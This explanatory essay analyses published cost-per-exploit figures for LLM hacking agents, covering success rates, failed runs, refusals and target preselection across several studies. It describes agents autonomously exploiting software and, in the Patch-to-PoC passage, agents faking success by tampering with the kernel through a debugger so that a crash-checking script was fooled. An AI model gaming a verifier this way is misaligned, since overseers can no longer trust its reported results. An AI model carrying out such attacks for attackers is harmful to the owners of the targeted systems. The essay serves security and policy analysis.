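# What dollar-per-exploit comparisons between AI agents and human attackers count and leave out

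## What is a dollar-per-exploit figure, and how were the first ones computed?

A dollar-per-exploit figure is an estimate of what it costs to have an AI system break into a piece of software once. Researchers began publishing such figures in 2024. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable language model available, attack insecure test websites. They added up the bill for the model, which came to $9.81, and estimated that a human security analyst might cost about $80 for the same work.

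Newer figures appear in company reports and the trade press, and some are smaller. In July 2026 Quantro Security, a security company, put the median computing cost of a verified proof of concept (a demonstration that an attack on a given flaw works) at $2.83, according to the news site Forkast. The models have also changed a great deal since 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that its Mythos Preview model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The 2024 figures are therefore useless as current prices. They still matter, partly because they established the practice of comparing a computing bill with an hourly wage, and partly because people still cite them.

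### Some terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working procedure or program that uses the flaw to get the attacker something, such as other people's data or control of a server. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate jobs with separate costs. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, complain that much of the public debate uses "bug" for everything from a possible flaw flagged by a model to a finished attack, and treats all the counts as economically equal.

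A dollar-per-exploit figure measures what an exploit costs to produce, not what it would sell for. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits that used flaws unknown to Apple. That price is for exclusive, working access to a very hard target, and nobody could infer it from the cost of running a language model.

A one-day vulnerability is a disclosed flaw that the owner of a particular system has not yet patched. Many have an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, a public catalogue of known flaws. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maintainers do not yet know about.

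An agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command through a tool such as a browser or a terminal, reads the result, and decides on the next command. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. A run is one attempt by an agent at one target, ending in success, failure or cut-off. Providers charge for the model by the token, a unit of text that is often a piece of a word. They publish a list price per million tokens, which is lower for text the model reads than for text it writes.

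Agents fail often, so it matters how one counts success. The success rate, which many papers call pass at 1, is the share of single runs that succeed. Pass at 5 is the share of targets on which at least one of five runs succeeds, and it is usually a good deal higher. Cost per success is the total spent on runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. This equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate, which is how the 2024 studies all calculate it.

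### What a full account would hold

Model use is the easy item to measure because the provider meters it. Pesoli and colleagues multiply the number of runs by the cost of an average run, which is the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes, each at list price. They then add the cost of tools: machines to build the target software on, sandboxes (sealed-off environments) to run it in, indexing and storage.

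The cost should also include failed runs, because leaving them out can change the figure greatly. Pesoli and colleagues give the example of Mythos Preview. One run of that model, which cost under $50, found an old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic remarked that this number makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody can know beforehand which run will succeed. The whole campaign took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen further findings. If "several dozen" means between 24 and 48, the average cost per finding was at most about $417 to $833. The same work can therefore be reported as costing $50, $20,000 or several hundred dollars. None of these is the cost of an exploit, and some of the findings may be duplicates or minor.

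Target search is the work done before anyone starts counting the agent's costs. Someone decides which websites, programs or files the agent will attack, and may filter them first so that the agent sees only promising ones, which is called preselection. If a person has spent a week picking fifty likely targets out of thousands, or a stranger has already published a description of the flaw, the cost figure leaves out that work even though the agent benefits from it.

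People also have to write the scaffold and the prompt, set up the targets, restart stuck runs and read the output. Some of this work is a fixed cost, paid once however many exploits follow. The rest is part of the marginal cost, the extra spending needed for one more success. A figure that covers only marginal cost might be about right for someone who wants ten thousand exploits but much too low for someone who wants one.

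Access is harder to price. Using the list price, which is what an ordinary customer pays, assumes that the provider will sell to the attacker and that the model will comply with the request. An attacker may have to spend time or money to meet those conditions.

Finally, a verifier, which may be a test program or a person, has to establish that the exploit worked. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* covers flaws in add-ons for a popular website system. Yu, a researcher whose team found the flaws, said in the article that checking each one by hand took 30 to 60 minutes, and called human review the main bottleneck. The 2024 studies assume a security expert costs $50 an hour, so the checking would cost $25 to $50 per flaw, more than the $20 in the headline. An attacker might skip some of this checking, since they can see from the target whether an attack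 has worked, but a defender can't skip it if they want a maintainer to act on their report.

Pesoli and colleagues, who write mainly about defenders, list sixteen fields that any report on an AI vulnerability campaign should fill in. These include the number of runs, the cost of the failed ones, the hours people spent on validation, the engineering effort behind the scaffold, and spending on computing and tools. Most of these fields would be blank for the 2024 studies. Their dollar figures include model use at list price and allow for failed runs, but they omit target search, human work, tools, access and verification on the agent's side.

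### Websites, February 2024

In the website study, Fang and colleagues tested fifteen vulnerabilities, each on its own sandboxed site with a working front end and database. They rated four easy, six medium and five hard. GPT-4 had a browser, a terminal, a Python interpreter and six public documents on web hacking. Its prompt encouraged it to be creative and to try something else when a strategy failed, but did not tell it which kind of flaw a site contained. OpenAI's interface limited each run to ten minutes.

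GPT-4 made five runs on each of the 15 sites and succeeded in 32 of the 75 (42.7%). It broke into 11 of the sites at least once, a pass at 5 of 73.3%. The agent succeeded every time on two of the easy sites, once in five runs on several harder ones, and never on four others.

For the cost, Fang and colleagues describe measuring the tokens in five runs of their best agent. The average bill was $4.189. Dividing by the success rate gives the figure they published:

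$4.189 ÷ 0.427 = $9.81

They do not say in their cost analysis which sites those five runs attacked, and they give the cost in dollars without token counts. Runs on a difficult site are likely to cost more because the agent takes more steps. Successful attacks took an average of 5 tool calls on the simplest site and 48 on the most laborious. An average of only five runs is not precise enough to justify the third decimal place in $4.189.

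In their introduction, Fang and colleagues mistakenly describe $9.81 as the cost "to attempt a hack on a website". An attempt costs $4.19, and $9.81 is the average cost of a successful hack.

The human side starts from a salary of $100,000 a year, which they convert to about $50 an hour. That is the plain salary spread over some 2,000 working hours, with nothing for overheads. After carrying out several of the hacks themselves, they judged that checking a site by hand for one particular vulnerability would take about 20 minutes. An analyst who does not know what is wrong with a site has to check for several things, and they allowed for five attempts:

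5 × 20 minutes = 100 minutes, and 100 minutes at $50 an hour = $83

They rounded this to "approximately $80", about eight times the cost of the agent.

### One-day vulnerabilities, April 2024

Real software may be harder to exploit than test websites, which are built to be broken. Two months later, most of the same group answered this objection in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). They collected fifteen real flaws in open-source software, fourteen from the CVE database and one from an academic paper. They included flaws in website software, a Python package and a tool for managing containers, the isolated compartments in which much server software runs. More than half were rated high or critical in severity.

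The agent had only 91 lines of code and again ran on GPT-4. Unlike the website agent, it could read the CVE description of the flaw it was supposed to exploit, which was a large advantage. It succeeded in 40% of its runs and exploited thirteen of the fifteen flaws at least once in five tries.

This is the one study of the three in which a reader can rebuild the cost of a run from its parts. An average run read 347,000 tokens and wrote 1,700. OpenAI's list price at the time was $10 per million tokens in and $30 per million out:

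347,000 tokens in = $3.47, and 1,700 tokens out = $0.05, together $3.52

Nearly all the money goes on reading. Whenever the agent opens a page or runs a command, the tool may hand back a full web page or a long terminal log, and the model has to take that in before it makes its next move. The commands it writes in reply are short. Dividing by the success rate gives the cost of an exploit:

$3.52 ÷ 0.40 = $8.80

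For the human, Fang and colleagues used the website study's rate of $50 an hour and estimated 30 minutes per vulnerability, or $25. On these figures, the human costs 2.8 times as much as the agent. They dropped the website study's allowance for five attempts, which is reasonable enough if the human also reads the description and so knows what to try, though they don't say so. They also don't say where the 30 minutes comes from. In the website study, the authors had at least done some of the hacks before estimating a time.

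As they note, the gap is much smaller than February's eightfold gap. It shrank almost entirely because the estimate of human time fell from 100 minutes to 30. The agent's cost per success fell by only about a dollar.

### Teams of agents, June 2024

The one-day agent mostly failed without the CVE description, so the group tried to fix that in its next study with a more elaborate scaffold. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, June 2024, later revised) divides the work among several agents. A planning agent explores the website and decides what looks promising. A manager agent then calls on specialists, each with its own prompt and documents for one type of attack, and passes on what earlier specialists have found. In one run described in the paper, the manager sent out three specialists three times each.

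The flaws in the test set, which the title calls "zero-day", were new to the model because they became public after its training data ended, and the agents got no description of them. But the flaws all came from public records and had CVE numbers, and the maintainers knew about them, so they were not zero-days in the stricter sense.

An average run cost $4.39, again at $10 and $30 per million tokens. That is surprisingly little for a whole team, compared with $3.52 for a single agent. One likely reason is that the researchers had learned where the money goes, and stripped images, styling and other irrelevant matter out of each web page before the model read it. In their cost analysis they use a success rate of 18%:

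$4.39 ÷ 0.18 = $24.39

Fang and colleagues allow the human an hour and a half to explore a website. At the same $50 an hour, that comes to $75, about three times the agent's cost. They call the human estimate higher, "but not dramatically higher", a more modest reading than they gave the similar ratio in April.

The cost analysis uses a success rate of 18%, but the results section of the same paper reports 33.3% for the agent team on single runs. The cost analysis does not explain the difference. At 33.3%, each success would cost about $13, and the human would be nearly six times as expensive instead of three. One of the rates may be left over from an earlier set of experiments, but a reader can't tell which is right. The published $24.39 is the less favorable figure for the agent. Because a run cost almost the same in the April and June studies, the uncertain success rate accounts for nearly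 all of the difference between $8.80 and $24.39.

### Measured agents, estimated humans

| Study | Cost of a run | Success rate | Agent's cost per success | Assumed human time | Human cost | Human cost ÷ agent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, February 2024 | $4.19 | 42.7% | $9.81 | 5 × 20 minutes | about $80 | 8 |
| One-day flaws, April 2024 | $3.52 | 40% | $8.80 | 30 minutes | $25 | 2.8 |
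| Agent teams, no description, June 2024 | $4.39 | 18% | $24.39 | 90 minutes | $75 | 3.1 |

The researchers measured the figures in the second, third and fourth columns by running the agents, counting tokens and checking whether the attacks worked. The samples were small, but anyone with the same prompts and targets could have repeated the exercise. The researchers used judgement to estimate the figures in the human columns, and did not time an analyst on the fifteen websites. The wage is a single estimate that the group made in February and used again in April and June, so the three studies do not provide three independent estimates of what a human costs.

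The estimates also lack a human success rate. The agent's figure includes the cost of failed runs, because the researchers divide by the share of runs that succeed. Apart from the five attempts in the website study, the human estimates assume that an expert always produces an exploit in the allotted time. Real experts sometimes fail. If a human working for half an hour in the one-day study also succeeded 40% of the time, the human cost per success would rise from $25 to $62.50, and the agent would look seven times cheaper instead of 2.8 times.

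So leaving out the human's success rate, by itself, makes the human look cheaper. The guessed times could err in either direction. In the one-day study, the agent loses its cost advantage if an expert with the CVE description needs only ten or eleven minutes, which is the break-even time at $50 an hour. In the website study, the people who estimated the time had also built the sites, so they would probably be quicker than a stranger. None of this shows that the published ratios are wrong, but a ratio like 2.8 is a guessed human cost divided by a measured agent cost, and the guess could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

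The agent and human figures also cover slightly different sets of targets. GPT-4 never exploited two of the fifteen one-day flaws or four of the fifteen websites. Its cost per success is an average over the targets it could exploit, though it includes the cost of failed runs on the others. The human estimate excludes no targets. Someone who needed one of those two flaws exploited could not have bought that from the agent for $8.80, or probably for any multiple of that price.

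### What the authors warned, and what later writers kept

Fang and colleagues said much of this themselves. In the website study, they write that their cost analysis is not meant to show the exact cost of hacking a website, and that a full analysis would require knowing how criminal hacking organisations work internally. They call their numbers "rough approximations" meant to give an intuition for the costs. In the one-day study, they ask readers to treat the human labour figures as estimates and to look only at the trend. In the agent-teams study, they state that the estimates do not reflect the full cost of a real hacking operation. They add that exploiting a vulnerability is only one part of an attack, since an intruder usually has to move through the victim's systems before doing any harm.

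The website study's stated reason for publishing dollar figures is to draw attention to the possibility that autonomous hacking could make economic sense. Fang and colleagues add that agents are easy to run in parallel and that model prices had been falling, so a rough figure that already favoured the agent seemed worth reporting. The third study includes dollar figures mostly so that readers can compare the new agents with the old ones. More broadly, all three papers aim to get the companies that provide language models to think harder about how they release them. The group told OpenAI about the website and one-day results before publication and withheld the prompts from both papers.

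Rough numbers are good enough for these purposes. An order-of-magnitude estimate can show that a kind of attack has become affordable, but it can't support a claim that the agent is 2.8 times cheaper than a person. The website study is not entirely consistent in its caution. Its section on cost includes warnings about the comparison, but its introduction and conclusion repeat the comparison with only the word "likely" to qualify it.

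Later writers have mostly repeated the short version of the comparison. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats from AI agents, says that the economics of autonomous attacks significantly favour the attacker. Its example is that GPT-4 can carry out one-day exploits "for a few dollars each time", which is less than human attackers cost. The survey leaves out the original warnings and doesn't mention that the human cost was an estimate. "A few dollars" fits the $3.52 cost of a single run, but understates the $8.80 cost of a successful exploit. The survey also gives GPT-4's success rate as 87%, which is the rate of succeeding at least once in five attempts. A reader who combines the two figures will conclude that one cheap run nearly always works, but single runs failed more often than not.

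Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, word their claims more carefully but rest more of their argument on the studies. They argue for a change in defensive policy, in which defenders would build their own offensive agents and keep them in closely audited environments. Attackers used to ignore small and obscure systems, they reason, because only a widely used target could repay the fixed costs of reverse engineering, building an exploit and validating it. They then cite the one-day and agent-teams studies as evidence that AI systems are "already beginning to lower these economic barriers".

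That may well be true, and the studies do show that a short program and a few dollars' worth of tokens could do work that used to need an expert. But Fang and colleagues left out most of the costs that Zhuo and colleagues have in mind. The 2024 figures exclude the cost of setting up the software under attack, writing the scaffold and checking by hand that an exploit had worked, all of which the researchers did themselves. The figures cover only the marginal cost of another run once all that was in place. Zhuo and colleagues repeat neither the dollar amounts nor the warnings attached to them, so a reader would have to go back to the original studies to notice the difference.

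News reports do sometimes include the caveats. In its report on the $2.83 figure, Forkast states that the number covers only computing and leaves out the other costs of a real attack, but in the next sentence, which begins with "Nevertheless", it calls the shift structural.

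## Are failed runs and retries counted?

Fang and colleagues counted failed runs in all three 2024 studies by dividing the average cost of a run by the success rate. That gives the right price for an attacker who doesn't care which target is breached. For someone who needs to break into one particular system, or who wants to exploit as many different flaws as possible, the cost calculated from the same runs can be more than twice as high. Some later figures leave out failed runs entirely.

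### The formula

Suppose an agent has a probability R of exploiting a given target in a single run, and a run costs C on average. If the runs are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the next, the agent needs 1/R runs on average to succeed once. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four. The expected cost of a success is then

C × (1 ÷ R) = C ÷ R

Erol, El and colleagues (2025) named this quantity in *Cost-of-Pass*. They developed it to compare language models on arithmetic, science questions and competition mathematics, and took the idea from the economics of production, where a producer's efficiency depends on the least it can spend per unit of output. Irregular, a company that sets hacking challenges for new AI models, proposes the same measure for security tests in *When Success Rates Mislead*, under the name "Expected Cost per Success".

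C has to be an average over every run, including the failures. The formula C ÷ R still holds if failures cost more than successes. If a successful run costs S and a failed one costs F, the attacker pays on average for (1/R − 1) failures before one success, and the total, S + F × (1/R − 1), equals C ÷ R.

Expected cost is an average, so an unlucky attacker will pay more. Irregular gives the example of a challenge that a model solves in 1% of runs at $1 a run, for an expected cost of $100. An attacker with $100 to spend would still have a 37% chance of no success, and would need about $300 for a 95% chance of at least one.

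If the success rate R is zero, the cost-of-pass is infinite, because no number of runs will produce a success. Researchers can't observe R directly and see only how many of a handful of runs succeed. An agent that can exploit a flaw in 20% of runs will still fail five runs in a row about a third of the time. Irregular therefore wants evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up. A task still unsolved after $10,000 worth of tokens may well be beyond the model, but failure after $2 is almost no evidence of that.

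It is fair to assume that runs are independent when researchers reset a sandbox before each one. That assumption is much less reliable on a live system, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders, who may then block that way in. Irregular thinks expected cost is a good measure of the risk from criminals who attack many systems and can tolerate failures. For a state-backed group with one sensitive target, the chance of getting in within the first few tries could matter more.

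### Moving on or trying again

In the website study, Fang and colleagues published a success rate for each of the fifteen sites, so a reader can work out a cost for each. The table uses their overall average of $4.19 a run for every site because they gave no per-site averages. Runs on the harder sites probably cost more.

| Number of sites | Successes in five runs | Cost per success on such a site |
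|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | $4.19 |
| 3 | 4 | $5.24 |
| 1 | 3 | $6.98 |
| 2 | 2 | $10.47 |
| 3 | 1 | $20.95 |
| 4 | 0 | no finite estimate |

The published $9.81 is a pooled ratio, the cost of all 75 runs (about $314) divided by the 32 successes. About $84 of that cost went to four sites that the agent never exploited. The pooled ratio is what an attacker would pay per success if they tried each site once and moved on whatever the result. An attacker who has to keep trying one site needs the ratio for that site, which ranges from $4.19 to $20.95 for the eleven sites the agent exploited. The cost of exploiting the other four is unknown, except that $21 per site wasn't enough.

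An attacker also learns from a failed run that the site is probably hard to exploit. Averaged over every possible order of the five runs, a first run on a site succeeded 43% of the time, but a second run on a site where the first had failed succeeded only 24% of the time. The rate fell because the sites left after a failure are mostly hard ones, not because the agent got worse. At $4.19 a run, a success costs about $10 on a fresh site and about $17 on a site where one run has already failed, so an attacker with plenty of interchangeable targets does better to move on after a failure.

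This limits the independence assumption. Runs against one site may well be independent, in the sense that the agent starts afresh each time. But an attacker who doesn't know how hard the site is can't keep using the average success rate after several failures.

### Thirty successes, thirteen flaws

The one-day study raises a different problem, which is what to count as a success. Its 75 runs, at $3.52 each, cost $264, and dividing that by the 30 that succeeded gives the published $8.80. The 30 successes covered only thirteen different flaws, however. Seventeen of them produced an exploit that the agent had already produced in another run, and an attacker has little use for a second copy. The cost per distinct flaw is much higher:

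$264 ÷ 13 flaws = $20.31

That is not far below the $25 that Fang and colleagues assumed for a human expert.

A pass at k rate has to be paired with the cost of k runs. The study's headline success rate of 87% is a pass at 5, so the cost per exploit is the cost of five runs divided by that rate, or $17.60 ÷ 0.867 = $20.31. Dividing the cost of one run by the same rate gives $3.52 ÷ 0.867 = $4.06, which is too low because it leaves out the other four runs.

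The $20.31 is too high in one respect. It includes the cost of all five runs even if the first one works, when a sensible attacker would stop. Fang and colleagues did not publish a success rate for each flaw in this study, but the possible rates are limited because the 30 successes were spread over thirteen flaws, with at most five each. For any such spread, an attacker who stopped at the first success, and gave up on a flaw after five failures, would have needed between 34 and 40 runs on average instead of 75, or $9.20 to $10.80 per distinct flaw. So the published $8.80 is a reasonable approximation for an attacker who wants each exploit once, provided that they can tell when to stop.

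### Knowing when to stop

An attacker who wants to stop at the first success needs a way to recognize it. In the one-day study, Fang and colleagues judged every run by hand, so stopping early would have meant having a person check each run as it finished. For some kinds of flaw, a program can check for success at almost no cost. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, relied on a tool that detects when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. They had seen no false alarms from it in their search of FFmpeg, a widely used library for handling video. They had no equivalent tool for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong people, where the program doesn't crash but does something its designers didn't intend.

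An agent can also fool an automatic verifier. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel, and used a script that counted a run as a success if the kernel crashed. In four cases, the agent caused an unrelated crash by using a debugger to tamper with the running kernel, for instance by altering its memory. The researchers found these cases by reading the logs, reclassified them as failures and added a rule to the script to catch similar ones. An attacker using the original script would have stopped too early, with a worthless program. Such false successes make the reported cost per success too low, because they are counted as successes but give the attacker nothing.

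### What a failed run costs

Failed runs usually cost more than successful ones, because an agent stops when it reaches its goal and otherwise continues until it gives up or hits a limit. In one of Irregular's challenges, the model had to move between machines in a network and exploit a one-day vulnerability, and it succeeded in about 4% of runs. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, and the average over all runs was $40.18. The expected cost per success, including failed runs, was $965, or 135 times the cost of a successful run. In another challenge, which involved the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme, a successful run cost $2.87 and the expected cost per success was $224.

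These figures are rough too. The success rates, 4.16% and 1.7%, are about what one success in 24 runs and one in 60 would give. Irregular doesn't state the counts, but if each challenge had only one success, a second success would have roughly halved its expected cost.

Pu and colleagues give a fuller breakdown, based on far more successes. They tested the agent on a hundred flaws from a Google program that rewards people for exploiting the Linux kernel. The agent received the patch that fixed each flaw and had to write a program that triggered the flaw in the unpatched kernel. Triggering a flaw is only part of exploiting it, since crashing the kernel doesn't give an attacker control. Each run could last up to ten hours, with no limit on spending.

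The agent succeeded in 56 of the hundred cases using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its highest reasoning setting. Successful runs cost $2.49 on average and failed runs $5.96, so failed runs accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total cost. The average over all runs was $4.02, which makes the cost per success $4.02 ÷ 0.56 = $7.18. With GPT-5.1 Codex at medium reasoning, the agent succeeded in 47 cases. Successful runs cost $2.57 on average and failed runs $6.52, for a total of $9.91 per success. Comparing only successful runs would hide most of the difference between the two models, because the average costs of those runs are only $0.08 apart.

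The costs Carlini and colleagues give for two of Mythos Preview's exploits leave out failed attempts. Both exploits attack known flaws in the Linux kernel; one cost under $1,000 and the other under $2,000. The researchers chose them from forty attempts, more than half of which succeeded. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, the average cost per success, counting failures, could be up to twice the average cost of an attempt. It would be higher still if failures cost several times more, as in Irregular's challenge. But the researchers picked exploits that showed off the model's abilities, and these may have cost more than a typical success.

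### What another try buys

An attacker deciding whether to keep trying needs to know the marginal cost of another success, not just the average cost per success. The marginal cost can be much higher.

Pu and colleagues tested this by running GPT-5.1 Codex Max a second time on all hundred kernel flaws. It succeeded on 52, including seven it had missed the first time, so the total rose from 56 to 63. If every flaw had been equally hard, two runs with those success rates should have solved about 79. The researchers then ran the agent again on the remaining 37 flaws, and it solved one more. Further attempts solved none.

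The table shows the estimated cost of those retries for an attacker who reran only the failures. The estimates assume that neither successful nor failed runs change in cost after the first round.

| Round | Flaws attempted | Newly solved | Cost of the round | Cost per newly solved flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 56 | $402 | $7.18 |
| 2 | 44 | 7 | about $238 | about $34 |
| 3 | 37 | 1 | about $217 | about $217 |
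| 4 | 36 | 0 | about $215 | no finite estimate |

After three rounds, the average cost is still only about $13 per solved flaw, but the last flaw solved cost about $217, and spending another $215 solved no more. Pu and colleagues conclude that one repetition is well worthwhile but that further ones bring diminishing returns.

As with the websites, the reason is that the flaws left after each round are the ones the agent is worse at solving. In the first round, for example, it solved 29% of the flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations and 64% of the rest. An attacker who budgeted $718 for the whole set, at $7.18 for each of its hundred flaws, would run out of money with more than thirty still unsolved.

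### Caps and refusals

Any experiment has to cut off runs that aren't making progress, and the cut-off affects the cost per success. A higher limit means spending more on failing runs but ending fewer that were about to succeed. Irregular's network challenge allowed each run 1,000 steps, and failed runs cost around $42 each. If every successful run had finished before spending $10, a $10 cap would have cut the expected cost per success from $965 to $240 or less. A cap would have helped much less for the kernel flaws, since the most expensive success with GPT-5.1 Codex Max cost $8 and the most expensive failure only $10.90.

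Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured the effect of a spending cap in *Beyond Success Rate*. In tests that ran up to July 2026, they ran a range of models on Cybench, a collection of 39 security puzzles in which the agent has to recover a hidden string of characters. Each model tried each puzzle three times, and most could spend up to $2.10 per attempt. The researchers then worked out which of the finished runs would still have succeeded under a cap of $0.80. Because they applied both caps to the same runs, luck plays no part in the difference between the results.

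DeepSeek v4 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download, solved 76.1% of the puzzles under the lower cap and 86.4% under the higher one. The published average cost per solve rose from $1.03 to $1.45, but each extra solve cost about $4.60, more than four times the average under the lower cap. This is because the extra budget added $18.45 to the bill and the equivalent of 4.0 solved puzzles. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 39 puzzles. Kassianik and colleagues put the gain between 4.3 and 17.1 percentage points, which would mean each extra solve cost between about $2.80 and $11.

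Some models gain much more than others from a bigger budget. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, gained 18.8 points from spending above $0.80, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6, because it had usually finished by then. The agents were not told they had a budget. An agent told by an attacker to be quick might do better under a tight cap than these replays suggest.

The published costs per solve in this study appear to contain a mistake. DeepSeek v4 Pro had a cap of $0.75 per attempt, so one attempt at each of the 39 puzzles could cost at most $29.25, yet the study gives a total of $64.58. Restarts after technical errors might explain part of the difference, since Kassianik and colleagues list several for this model. But Claude Opus 4.8 has no restarts listed, and its total of $94.58 is also more than 39 attempts at $2.10, which come to $81.90. The study probably added up the cost of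 all three attempts at each puzzle, then divided by the average number of solves in a single pass. If so, the published costs per solve are about three times too high. The last column of the table divides each total by the number of successful attempts in all three passes.

| Model | Cap | Success rate | Refused attempts | Total cost | Published cost per solve | Recomputed cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
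| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $42.47 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $48.88 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 of 117 | $30.43 | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $94.58 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | $36.63 | $1.43 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% | 0 of 114 | $64.58 | $3.78 | $1.29 |
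| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $1.55 | $0.42 | $0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | 117 of 117 | $1.64 | none | none |

The correction divides every figure by roughly the same number, so it hardly affects comparisons between models or between caps. An extra solve with DeepSeek v4 Flash costs about $1.54 instead of $4.60, which is still more than four times the average of $0.34 per solve under the lower cap.

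GPT-5.6 Sol is the cheapest model in the table by either measure, but it solved fewer than one puzzle in ten. It refused 106 of its 117 attempts and succeeded in the other eleven. Kassianik and colleagues ended an attempt at the first refusal and counted it as a failure, which is fair, but refusals cost very little. Claude Fable 5 refused every time, at less than 1.5 cents an attempt. Refusals therefore lower the success rate without adding much to the total cost, and the cost per success reflects only the few attempts that went ahead. Sol could not have been used to solve the remaining puzzles at $0.42 each, or at $0.14.

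Whether retrying after a refusal is worthwhile depends on why the model refused. If refusals are partly random, an attacker can ask again for a cent or two, and the refusal counts in the formula like any other cheap failure. If the model always refuses a certain kind of task, R is zero for that task and retries waste money. A change in the user's status may matter more than whether refusals are random or consistent. After the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, Sol's success rate was 87.2%, although they caution that other things may have changed between the runs before and after the check.

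### One search, many findings

Each run discussed so far had one goal. But a single campaign to find unknown flaws can turn up many, and someone then has to decide how much of the total cost to assign to each.

The OpenBSD search, which took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000, is the best-documented case. Carlini and colleagues gave copies of Mythos Preview the operating system's source code, a sealed-off machine to run it on and a short request to find a vulnerability. They pointed each copy at a different file so that the copies wouldn't find the same flaw hundreds of times. The run that cost under $50 found a 27-year-old flaw in how OpenBSD tracks which network data has arrived. The flaw would let an attacker anywhere on the network crash a machine that responds to ordinary internet connections. The search also produced several dozen other findings, which Carlini and colleagues considered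 less critical.

An attacker who wanted a flaw this serious, and had no use for the others, would have to count the whole $20,000 as its cost. Even that is a shaky estimate of the cost of finding another. One success in a thousand runs is statistically compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 180 and 1 in 40,000, so at $20 a run the expected cost is between about $3,600 and $800,000. The estimate is also shaky because the researchers singled out this flaw after the search was over, and any search that finds flaws will have a most serious one.

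If the other findings have some value, part of the cost should be assigned to them, but there is no single correct way to divide it, just as there is none for dividing the cost of a cow between beef and leather. An equal split assigns several hundred dollars to each finding, whether it is a remote crash or a trivial flaw. A split by value might be more sensible. Suppose the search cost the full $20,000, there were 36 other findings, and the crash flaw was worth as much as all of them together. The crash flaw would then account for $10,000 and the others for about $278 each. This method requires a price for every finding, and nobody has published those. For someone who was going to run the whole search anyway for the other findings, the marginal cost of the crash flaw was zero.

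An attacker or defender deciding whether to run such a search can compare the $20,000 cost with the value of everything they expect to find. Someone needs to divide the cost only to quote a price per flaw, and that price depends on how they divide it.

Carlini and colleagues don't give the total number of flaws found in the FFmpeg search, so readers can't calculate even an average cost per flaw. Several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw, which the researchers consider hard to turn into a working exploit, along with several other vulnerabilities they describe as important. Three of the other flaws had been fixed by the time they wrote, and many more were still going through private disclosure to the maintainers.

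## Who chose the target, and what was the agent told?

Researchers choose what the agent attacks and what it is told, so even if they count every failed run, they can report a cost that few attackers could match. In the one-day study, an exploit cost $8.80 when GPT-4 could read a description of the flaw, and would have cost between $53 and $264 without it.

Researchers may preselect by keeping only the flaws they can reproduce, telling the agent what the flaw is, pointing it at the right file or machine, or choosing targets that look weak. Most studies use more than one of these methods. Attackers can use most of them too, though they sometimes have to pay to do so.

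### Flaws that work in a laboratory

Researchers need their own copy of the vulnerable software to test an agent safely, so Fang and colleagues left closed-source programs out of the one-day study. They also dropped open-source flaws they couldn't reproduce, for instance because a container was broken or the CVE description was too vague. They report the fifteen flaws they kept but not how many they rejected.

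Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) used a similar filter to build *CVE-Bench*, a test set of 40 critical flaws in web applications. They considered flaws published over six weeks in 2024 and kept those they could reproduce in free, open-source applications. They spent 5 to 24 person-hours per flaw setting up the software and getting an exploit working.

It is unclear which way this filter biases the results overall. A broken container wouldn't hinder an attacker, because the victim already has the software running. But vague descriptions do make an attack harder, so leaving out the flaws that had them probably raised the success rate of an agent that relied on the descriptions.

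### With and without the description

Fang and colleagues repeated the one-day test without the CVE descriptions, and GPT-4's pass at 5 fell from 87% to 7%, or from thirteen flaws to one. They give neither a single-run success rate nor a new cost per run for this version. But if a run still cost $3.52, the 75 runs cost $264, and an agent that exploited one flaw at least once in five tries had between one and five successes:

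$264 ÷ 5 = $53, and $264 ÷ 1 = $264

The cost per distinct flaw is $264 in either case, thirteen times the $20.31 it cost with descriptions.

The assumption that runs cost the same with or without the description looks reasonable. GPT-4 took an average of 21.3 actions without it and 24.3 with it, so the runs without it may have been slightly cheaper. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran three agents on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The simplest agent cost $0.60 per run without a description and $0.70 with one. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, cost $0.80 without and $1.00 with, and an improved version of the June 2024 agent team cost $1.70 either way. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents with a description may explore further and so take more steps.

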